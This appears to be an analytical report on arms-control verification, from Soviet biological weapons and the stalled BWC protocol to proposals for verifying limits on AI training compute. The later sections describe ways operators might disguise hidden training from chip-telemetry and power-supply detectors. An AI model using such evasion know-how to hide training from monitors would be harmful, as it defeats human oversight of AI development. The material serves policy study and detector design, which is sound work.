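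The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention. A separate American accusation in 1981, that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins for attacks in South-East Asia, probably made these protests easier to dismiss. Witnesses there described a "yellow rain", but Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings, and CISSM concludes that the Soviet programme never produced those toxins.

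Independent scientists first reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they reconstructed the outbreak even though the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes, and asked survivors and relatives where each patient had lived and worked.

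They then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. The map placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Investigators inferred the date from five male patients who had spent little time in the area. The men lived and worked in other parts of the region but had attended army reserve classes at a base beside Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the reports from the city's airport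 showed wind from that direction.

Contaminated meat was unlikely to have caused a pattern of cases that followed the wind. In the Soviet account, animals fell ill in late March, before any people, but the earliest confirmed animal case the team could document was on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies in 1979 independently found that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

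One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases right beside the compound than farther south. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it thins, so it can reach more people at a distance even though each inhales less. They also did not know exactly where people had been inside the two military compounds.

The study established where the bacteria came from but not whether the laboratory had violated the convention. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine, which would have been legal, and a vaccine laboratory can also have an accident. According to Frontline, an American television programme, a former Biopreparat official said that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The release was the clearest physical evidence the Soviet programme ever produced, but it could not show the programme's purpose.

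### Two defectors and an admission

That evidence came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he defected to Britain and described the organisation over several months of questioning. In May 1990 the American and British governments protested to Moscow, but privately, because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already facing economic crisis and opposition from the army and the KGB.

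Biopreparat helped to write the official denial. Its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took the text to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibekov he knew that "none of what is written here is true". In further talks, Gorbachev first said he would find out, and then said his country had no biological weapons.

The Politburo had discussed the programme since at least November 1986. Negotiators were then working on the chemical treaty, and Soviet leaders expected foreign inspectors to visit their chemical plants, so they drew up an 18-month timetable for destroying the biological stockpile and the equipment for filling weapons. The military and Biopreparat repeatedly delayed the plan, and advanced research continued. The prospect of inspection persuaded the leadership to remove the most incriminating items, but not to end the programme.

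Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's leader when the Soviet Union dissolved, had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Early in 1992 he privately told the American and British governments that Soviet officials had lied. He formally ended the programme in April. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak.

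Western governments doubted that his orders had taken effect. The Spectator (1993) published part of an August 1992 letter in which the British and American foreign ministers feared that parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without his knowledge". That autumn Alibekov moved to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. He had run one of the largest production plants and knew much more about the programme as a whole than Pasechnik did.

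### The visits that broke down

A team of American and British experts made the first foreign visit to Biopreparat in January 1991, going to four of its main institutes. Their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some areas, and at one institute senior officials contradicted what a member of the technical staff had just told them. The team left convinced that the work was offensive, but it had no evidence that its hosts would accept as proof.

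A Soviet team, including Alibek, visited American sites that December. Alibek later wrote that he saw abandoned and converted buildings and realised that the American programme had ended. Other members of the team saw the same buildings but still reported that the programme existed, so better access alone would not have resolved the disagreement.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in which Russia admitted that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention until that March. The statement allowed visits to non-military biological sites in all three countries and promised access to military sites later. Visits over the next two years confirmed what Britain and the United States believed about Biopreparat. In 1994 Russian experts visited American and British sites under the same statement, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and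 claimed to see signs of weapons work there.

Russian officials used reciprocity to block further visits in two ways. They insisted that the governments first agree on definitions and detailed rules, claiming that the lack of rules had led to false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. President Clinton and senior American officials raised the matter repeatedly, but by 1996 the process had ended without any Western team entering the Russian military's own biological institutes.

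Those institutes remain closed to outsiders. Zilinskas reports that Russian officials again claim the Soviet programme was purely defensive, and he thinks Russia may build a new weapons programme. The lack of access is consistent with that possibility but does not confirm it.

### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

The convention's members began looking for a way to verify it in 1991, when they set up a group of government experts known as VEREX. By September 1993 the group had assessed the 21 measures in the table.

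| Type of measure | What VEREX assessed |
|---|---|
| Collecting and sharing information (6) | Publications, legislation, data on transfers, information shared between states, exchange visits, declarations |
| Remote observation (3) | Satellites, aircraft, sensors on the ground |
| Inspection from outside the site (3) | Sampling, observation, auditing |
| Visits and inspections on site (7) | Exchange visits, interviews, visual inspection, identification of key equipment, auditing, sampling, medical examinations |
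| Continuous monitoring on site (2) | Instruments, resident inspectors |

The experts found that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some measures would be more useful in combination. For example, a declaration lists what a plant makes, an audit shows whether its purchases match, and an interview can explain a discrepancy.

Several governments tested such visits in the 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands inspected a large vaccine plant, Britain ran a series of practice inspections, and Britain and Brazil held a joint visit. The governments generally reported that trained visitors could compare a site with its declaration without learning commercial secrets. Because the hosts cooperated and had nothing illegal to hide, the trials were useful for judging the burden on industry but gave little evidence of whether inspectors could catch a violator.

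A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate new measures, which met from January 1995. In March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have sent small teams on short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much they saw. States could also have asked each other for clarification.

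The draft provided for investigations of serious suspicions. Searching a suspected facility would have required a majority vote in the organisation's council, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention needs no such approval. Negotiators had weakened the draft partly to satisfy governments, including that of the United States, that wanted to protect their companies and laboratories.

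On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft even with changes. That December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year. The mandate still legally exists, but the group has not negotiated since.

### Was the draft worth having?

The United States argued that the protocol would endanger secrets without detecting a determined violator. Any visit to a legitimate plant might expose commercial methods or gaps in American defences against disease. A state with an illegal programme could keep the work at an undeclared site or clean up before the visitors arrived, and a satisfactory report might then give false reassurance.

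False alarms were a problem too, because so many innocent sites have suitable equipment. Suppose that two out of 1,000 declared sites are breaking the rules, and that a visit raises suspicion at 80 per cent of guilty sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones. The share of suspicious sites that are really guilty is

$$\frac{2\times0.80}{2\times0.80+998\times0.05}\approx0.03$$

The first check would flag about 50 innocent sites for every one or two guilty ones. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, about a third of the sites flagged by both would be guilty. This supports the provisions for clarification, which let states investigate a suspicion before accusing anybody. But the second check helps much less if the same ambiguity affects both, such as a plant's unusually large capacity or a host's protection of its secrets.

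Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, argued that it would make cheating riskier and more expensive, though they did not expect it to catch every violator. A state would be less comfortable cheating at a declared institute and might have to build a separate secret one, which would involve more people who could defect. States would also have a regular way to ask questions, instead of choosing between silence and a public accusation.

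The Soviet case gives this argument some support. Biopreparat hid inside institutes that the protocol would probably have required Moscow to declare, and the Politburo began removing its stockpile when it expected chemical weapons inspectors. But Soviet officials readily lied in the declarations that members began exchanging in the late 1980s to build confidence. A two-day visit to Vector, with its director choosing the rooms, would probably have exposed little.

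UN inspectors had much stronger powers in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 and could go anywhere. They found trade records showing that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and it disclosed more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. The inspectors had found the discrepancy largely by auditing, one of the VEREX measures, but it took them four years, even in a defeated country.

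The risk of exposing secrets was probably manageable for companies, as the trial visits suggested. It was harder to manage for biodefence laboratories, because the purpose of their work may be secret, and inspectors need to know that purpose. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, a Pentagon agency had built a small plant from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether others could do so unnoticed. The United States considered the projects legal, but it would have been alarmed by similar work in Russia.

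On this evidence, the protocol would have given governments more information about declared sites and a legal way to pursue their doubts, but it would not have reliably found a programme like Biopreparat. The United States was right that the protocol could not prove compliance, but rejecting it left the country relying on the intelligence methods that had missed most of Biopreparat before Pasechnik defected.

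### The talks since 2022

For two decades after the collapse, the members discussed national laws, laboratory safety and disease outbreaks but did not negotiate on verification. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) describes three existing layers of compliance measures (legally binding, politically binding and voluntary) and calls verification the missing fourth. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) says that states do not clearly agree on what verification would mean for this treaty.

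In December 2022 the review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. The group was supposed to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended another working group on verification, which would consider compulsory declarations, checks on and off site, and ways to investigate allegations. It also encouraged members to test possible measures with industry, but it did not propose inspections. The convention's support unit has three permanent posts and a fourth created only for 2023 to 2027. The draft would make the fourth permanent and add three more, for a total of seven, which would still be far too few to inspect on the OPCW's scale.

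Progress was slow until the deadline approached. Delegates had agreed on about half of the text by December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes reports from the meetings. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that they had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent by the end of the session in August 2026. They were further from a final agreement than this figure suggests, because no state has to accept any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report.

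The remaining disputes included trade sanctions, funding, the consensus rule and whether verification measures could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", 25 years after it had rejected a binding protocol. Delegates did agree on most of the text about which verification topics the next group would discuss. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December the whole process "risks imploding".

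The group had still not adopted the report when its final scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video to strengthen controls. Under the 2025 draft, the proposed verification group would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Members would then have to agree on any inspections and ratify a treaty making them binding.

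## Whether evaders adapted faster than inspectors

The Soviet Union and then Russia violated the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 years before admitting it. The table compares that delay with eleven other cases, three of them only alleged. A case begins when a state breaks its obligations, makes a false declaration or starts building a secret site. A case counts as established once the state admits it or inspectors confirm it. Start dates marked "about" could be off by a year or two, and intelligence agencies may have suspected some cases earlier than they have said.

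| Case | Began | First suspected | Established | Years to suspicion | Years to proof | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela flash (alleged test) | 1979 | 1979 | No | 0 | Open | Satellite sensor |
| Lop Nur (alleged test) | 2020 | By 2026 | No | Up to 6 | Open | Seismometer |
| Russia's 9M729 missile (alleged) | About 2008 | By 2014 | No | Up to 6 | Open | American intelligence |
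| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | 1983 | 1989 | 4 | 10 | Satellite, then admission |
| Iraq's enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | 9 | 9 | Defector, satellites, inspection |
| Natanz | About 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 1 | 2 | Exile group, then inspection |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | By 2007 | 2011 | Up to 6 | 10 | Human source, then IAEA analysis |
| Fordow | About 2006 | By 2009 | 2009 | Up to 3 | 3 | Intelligence, then Iran's own report |
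| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | 1992 | 1993 | 0 | 1 | Inspectors' samples |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1980 | 1992 | 5 | 17 | Accident, defectors, admission |
| Iraq's biological weapons | 1991 | 1991 | 1995 | 0 | 4 | Audit, admission, defector |
| Syria's chemical stocks | 2013 | 2014 | 2025 | 1 | 12 | Comparison of records, then a new government |

### Suspicion and proof

Five of the nine established cases took nine years or more to prove. Hidden biological and chemical weapons aroused suspicion within five years, but proof took between four and 17 years. Secret plants could go unnoticed for longer, but inspectors confirmed the Natanz plant and Iraq's enrichment program within about a year of the first firm clues. The delay at Krasnoyarsk was mostly political, because a satellite had shown the radar's position in 1983. Sensors recorded the Vela flash and the Lop Nur signal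 immediately, but nobody has established that either was a nuclear test.

Proof usually depended on insiders or on access. Insiders helped to expose at least five of the nine established cases. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. In four cases (both Iraqi ones, the Soviet programme and Syria's chemical stocks), proof came only after the violator had lost a war or its government had fallen. Better instruments would probably not have shortened those delays much. North Korea's false declaration is the only case that inspectors' own measurements largely settled, and even there the inspectors could not tell how much plutonium was missing.

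### Who gained, and when

Monitors should gain most where a violation has a fixed physical signature. They clearly gained with underground explosions, where the detection threshold fell about a hundredfold while the seismic waves stayed the same. The gain is less obvious for large facilities. Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* recounts that the United States discovered Israel's secret nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, two years or more after excavation began. Four decades later, Natanz took one or two years to become public, and private analysts took about 15 months to notice the Chinese silo field at Yumen. Satellites had improved enormously since Dimona, but somebody still had to look in the right place and recognise what was there.

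These are only a few sites. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012 and marks those that states may have built in secret. Adding the date outsiders discovered each secret plant would allow a much better test.

Evaders should do best where lawful activity looks the same as a violation. This fits the three biological and chemical cases, which took 11 years on average to prove. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states that want to limit a weapon also have a civilian use to protect. Evaders in these fields have kept an old advantage rather than gained a new one, and they have hardly needed to adapt.

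A third claim, that the largest improvements in verification followed an exposed failure or an existing treaty, is largely true of inspectors' rights. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews why the safeguards agreements of the 1970s were so weak against secret plants. Negotiators apparently expected intelligence agencies to find such plants, and thought that most states could not build a complete fuel industry alone. Iraq proved them wrong in 1991. Baker quotes Rafael Grossi, later head of the IAEA, as saying that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997.

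Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a similar pattern of sudden improvements after crises. For example, governments began combining trade and shipping data in new ways after learning of the smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer. In seismology, Richards and Zavales date the greatest improvements to the years after the 1963 test ban. The treaty helped cause them, because the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring one of their four conditions for supporting ratification.

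Satellites are the main exception. CORONA was photographing Soviet missile sites more than a decade before SALT I, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded when similar talks in 1964 had failed. The American experiments on muffled explosions are a partial exception, because they began in 2023, before the public accusation against China. A worried government can pay for sensors whenever it likes, but it needs other states' consent for inspections, and they have rarely given much before a shock.

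Individual evaders often adapted faster than inspectors. India took less than three years to learn how to hide its test preparations from American satellites, while the IAEA took six years to get a new protocol approved, and each state could then refuse it. But India's methods hid preparations at one test site, whereas a protocol or a seismic network covers many countries.

### The cases nobody found

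The table leaves out any evasion that outsiders never discovered, so it cannot show how often evaders succeed. It is also biased towards short delays in recent cases, because a violation that began in 2015 can be listed as established only if someone proved it within 11 years. If it stayed unproven for as long as the Soviet programme did, it would not enter the table until 2032. Any apparent improvement since 2000 may therefore come partly from missing cases. The table also omits false accusations, such as those over the Kara Sea earthquake and Soviet tests near the 150 kt limit.

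The same difficulty affects Baker's more encouraging conclusion that the strongest widely used system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. These systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that missed 63 per cent of attempts would still have about a one in 20 chance of detecting three out of three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even this calculation favours the inspectors, because an attempt they missed might never have become known.

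Baker gives two reasons to think that few secret nuclear arsenals exist. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige mainly if others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Israel and South Africa are exceptions, since neither was quick to announce its weapons. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, which a state might value because it could deny using them.

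States also choose what a treaty limits, and SALT I's negotiators left out missiles in storage. If governments avoid limits that they cannot check, inspectors will look more capable than they are, because they never have to attempt the hardest tasks. In the Biological Weapons Convention, however, governments agreed to a ban that they could not check.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that states so often refuse inspections that would work because an inspection that can find hidden weapons may also show an enemy what to bomb or where a defence is weak. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it as bargaining between a state that might arm and a rival that wants to stop it.

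In the model, the rival detects an attempt to arm with probability τ in each period. The attempt costs k and succeeds in that period with probability λ. Success is worth G more to the arming state than being caught and punished. A deal saves the two states S between them by avoiding the costs of arms and conflict, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. A deal can deter secret arming if

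$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

The left side is the largest reward that the state can expect to lose by cheating, either because its rival catches it or because its success reveals the new weapons. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance of success doubles and nothing else changes, they must detect about seven in eight.

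If a rival's own satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough to deter it, the two states need no inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to accept inspections, which make cheating easier to detect but also improve the rival's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would do better to attack or build more weapons than to keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if deterring cheating requires less openness than that. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

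The best evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The organisation that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed how he was protected while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated inspection teams, and recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed the danger. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such sensitive sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

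Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft were harder to limit this way because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, by British and French accounts, but Britain would not accept them at home. Its naval minister worried that they would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to defend it.

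The same worry led the INF negotiators to give up inspections at any time and place in favor of narrower ones, which they thought would protect most of their secrets. Iran's fear that inspectors' findings will help the United States choose targets is a more recent example of the same problem.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show that the trade-off caused most of that spending. They also argue that without the trade-off the 2003 Iraq war would have been avoided. This claim is harder to accept than their account of Saddam's motives, because it assumes Washington would have left him in power once inspectors found nothing.

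Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must both be seriously open to a deal before they can work out how to share information safely, and that today they are not. It is hard to tell from the INF case whether this openness or safer information sharing mattered more, because relations improved in the same years that negotiators found safer inspection methods.

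### Scoring treaties

A more systematic comparison comes from a two-day research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament held in April 2026. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. They used six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
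- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections start automatically
- what the treaty provides on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each had a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life each had a weight of 1.5, and the other two variables had lower weights.

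| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks.

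The weights are the team's own choices, and its online tool lets users change them. A more serious problem is that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores above the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect one another's stations at any time. The score also measures what a treaty provides for rather than whether violators get caught. The INF Treaty ranks third, but its inspections had ended years before the dispute over the 9M729. The scores are useful for comparing treaty designs, but they provide little evidence of whether evaders adapted faster than inspectors.

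Allison and Herzog address that question more directly with an index that subtracts monitors' ability to detect a secret nuclear programme from a state's ability to hide one. They start detection at 50 and hiding at 20, which gives −30 and puts monitors ahead. They chose these values to reflect what they regard as the current consensus, so the index does not measure who is ahead. They present it as a way to explore scenarios, including faster evasion with the help of AI.

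### The sceptics' case

Teller's 1958 remark about bootleggers and the police contains a serious argument. An evader chooses the time, place and method, and may need to succeed only once, while monitors have to watch everywhere all the time. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, built on this argument to oppose the treaty shortly before the US Senate rejected it. He argued that monitors could not detect small tests, and cited press reports that American intelligence could not tell whether Russia had tested a device that September.

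Spring thought the treaty's elaborate monitoring system was worse than none, because governments would treat a lack of evidence for a secret test as evidence that no test had happened. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no such system, at least created no illusion that cheats would be caught. Any punishment would also depend on the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

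Events have supported much of this. For example, China treated the CTBTO's first statement on Lop Nur as proof of its own innocence, and in 2017 Russia vetoed further work by the investigators of chemical attacks in Syria.

But evasion is also harder than Teller's comparison suggests. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a muffled 100-ton test, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, although it had no need to keep the work secret. Spring judges the treaty against perfect detection, but the fairer comparison is with having no test ban, which would let Russia and China openly test weapons of any size. Spring's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because better sensors can't prevent a veto.

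Spring counts the 1922 naval treaty as a failure because the powers moved their competition to cruisers and submarines and Japan renounced the treaty in 1934. Coe and Vaynman count it as a partial success because spending on large warships fell for over a decade. They agree on most of the facts. States largely kept to the limit that others could check and competed where there was no limit.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China do not want the stability that the United States wants. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests, however, that rivals do not need shared goals or trust if they can detect cheating quickly and both prefer the deal to an arms race. But the model also implies that states will often refuse inspections good enough to detect cheating quickly, so a sceptic could accept the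 model and still expect few treaties.

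## What the record implies for verifying AI agreements

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so nobody has had to verify compliance with one. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development (Willison, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (Fortune, 2026).

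Governments have moved more cautiously. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for discussing incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither commitment sets a limit that an inspector could measure.

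A measurable limit would probably apply to training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. The developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Using the finished model is called inference. Training the largest models occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Regulators measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators rely on developers to report these figures.

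*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a useful test case, an agreement under which the United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and submit it to monitoring. The table compares the tasks this would involve with older ones.

| Task | Older counterpart | Proposed methods | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Finding missile silos | Satellite images, heat, electricity use | Deployed, for coarse detection |
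| Measure how much computing they do | Accounting for nuclear material | Power meters, chip records, counters inside chips | Power meters deployed; the rest proposals |
| Confirm what ran on them | Telling explosions from earthquakes | Chip and power readings, network taps, re-running samples of the work | Prototype |
| Inspect without taking secrets | Confirming that an object is a warhead | Secure enclaves, jointly inspected software | Deployed for cloud customers; prototype for inspectors |
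| Find undeclared sites | Finding Natanz or Syria's reactor | Customs data, chip records, whistleblowers, intelligence | Customs data and intelligence deployed; the rest mostly proposals |

### How the methods work

Satellites can find a large data centre because it needs a big building, cooling equipment and a heavy power supply. Infrared images show its heat, and an electricity company can measure how much power it uses. Ansari, who rated the readiness of 20 methods from published research, considers this adequate for coarse detection. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no study of how often it would cause false alarms. Training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, which would hardly stand out among ordinary commercial buildings.

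To estimate how much computing a site does, inspectors need to know the number of chips N, the operations r that each can perform in a second, the fraction u of this capacity that the developer actually uses, and the time t:

$$C = N\,r\,u\,t$$

A site running 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of capacity would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Inspectors who came once a month, the interval at which the IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium, could therefore arrive after the run had crossed the threshold.

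Chip records would help to establish N. Each advanced chip would have an identity number, and its owners would report where it was from the factory to the scrapyard. Fewer than two dozen plants made such chips in 2023, so inspectors could check the first entry fairly easily. They could check later entries by timing signals. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, c, so a reply that takes a time t puts the chip within a distance

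$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without extracting the key or moving the key to another device. Counters inside the chips could measure computing directly, but Ansari reports that nobody has built a working prototype.

An inspector who knows how much computing took place still has to find out what it was for. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they also devised ways to disguise training and then improved the detector. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent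 when it first encountered the most difficult disguises. The method also assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would require protective hardware on the chip.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. CSET's *AI Verification* had earlier suggested monitoring the radiation a computer gives off when it runs code, but left it to later research to determine whether this was practical. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea by clamping a probe to one chip's power supply. Software trained to recognize the declared work flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. However, Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and then changes how the training is hidden, and the AI model was tiny by current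 standards.

Network taps copy the data passing between chips or between a data centre and the outside world. In the system proposed by Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the operator commits to a record of all the work, so that any later change would show. Inspectors choose random pieces of the record, and trusted computers supplied by both sides repeat them. If a fraction f of the pieces is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

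$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, re-running 300 chosen at random gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece, whether the run has 100,000 pieces or ten million. Re-running therefore takes little compute, but it only confirms the work in the record. Inspectors still need the network taps and power meters to show that the chips had no time left for anything else.

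Amodo is building a pilot of this approach on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for applying it to the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world.

Secure enclaves could let inspectors check work without seeing a company's secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program where the machine's owner cannot access it, then signs a statement of what it ran. Nvidia's H100 chip has one, but in April 2026 Ansari reported that enclaves on AI chips could not yet cover work spread over several chips. Another option is software that both sides inspect. In a demonstration described in Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic could inspect the code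 together before it ran on their private data. Such software resembles an information barrier for warheads. It is easier to examine than a sealed instrument, but both sides still have to trust the computer that runs it.

Finding undeclared sites is likely to be the hardest task, as it was in nuclear inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (features on the chip, network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation and all six were fully independent, at least one would expose it 98 per cent of the time. But the three that rely on people could all fail if the same small group kept the violation secret. If those three succeed or fail together,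 the figure falls to 94 per cent, and it would fall much further if the technical layers shared a weakness too.

Insiders often exposed violations of older treaties, so whistleblowing deserves more weight than its simplicity suggests. Baker and colleagues consider it ready to use now, but the technical layers of verification will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

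### What helped before, and whether AI has it

Verification improved most in seismology, and AI has some of the advantages that helped there. An explosion's seismic signature stayed fixed, funding began before a full test ban, civilian scientists wanted the same data, and the two sides eventually calibrated their instruments together.

Training has a physical signature. Adjusting a model's weights requires working backwards through its calculation, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass used in inference. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a constraint that a disguise cannot remove. The signature distinguishes training from inference, but not dangerous training from harmless training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements that any trained expert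 could check, whereas AI researchers have no accepted way to detect a harmful ability before it causes harm.

The computational signature of training is also shrinking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If this continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes fewer than 3 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold. Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests did not face a comparable yearly decline in the signal from a one-kiloton explosion.

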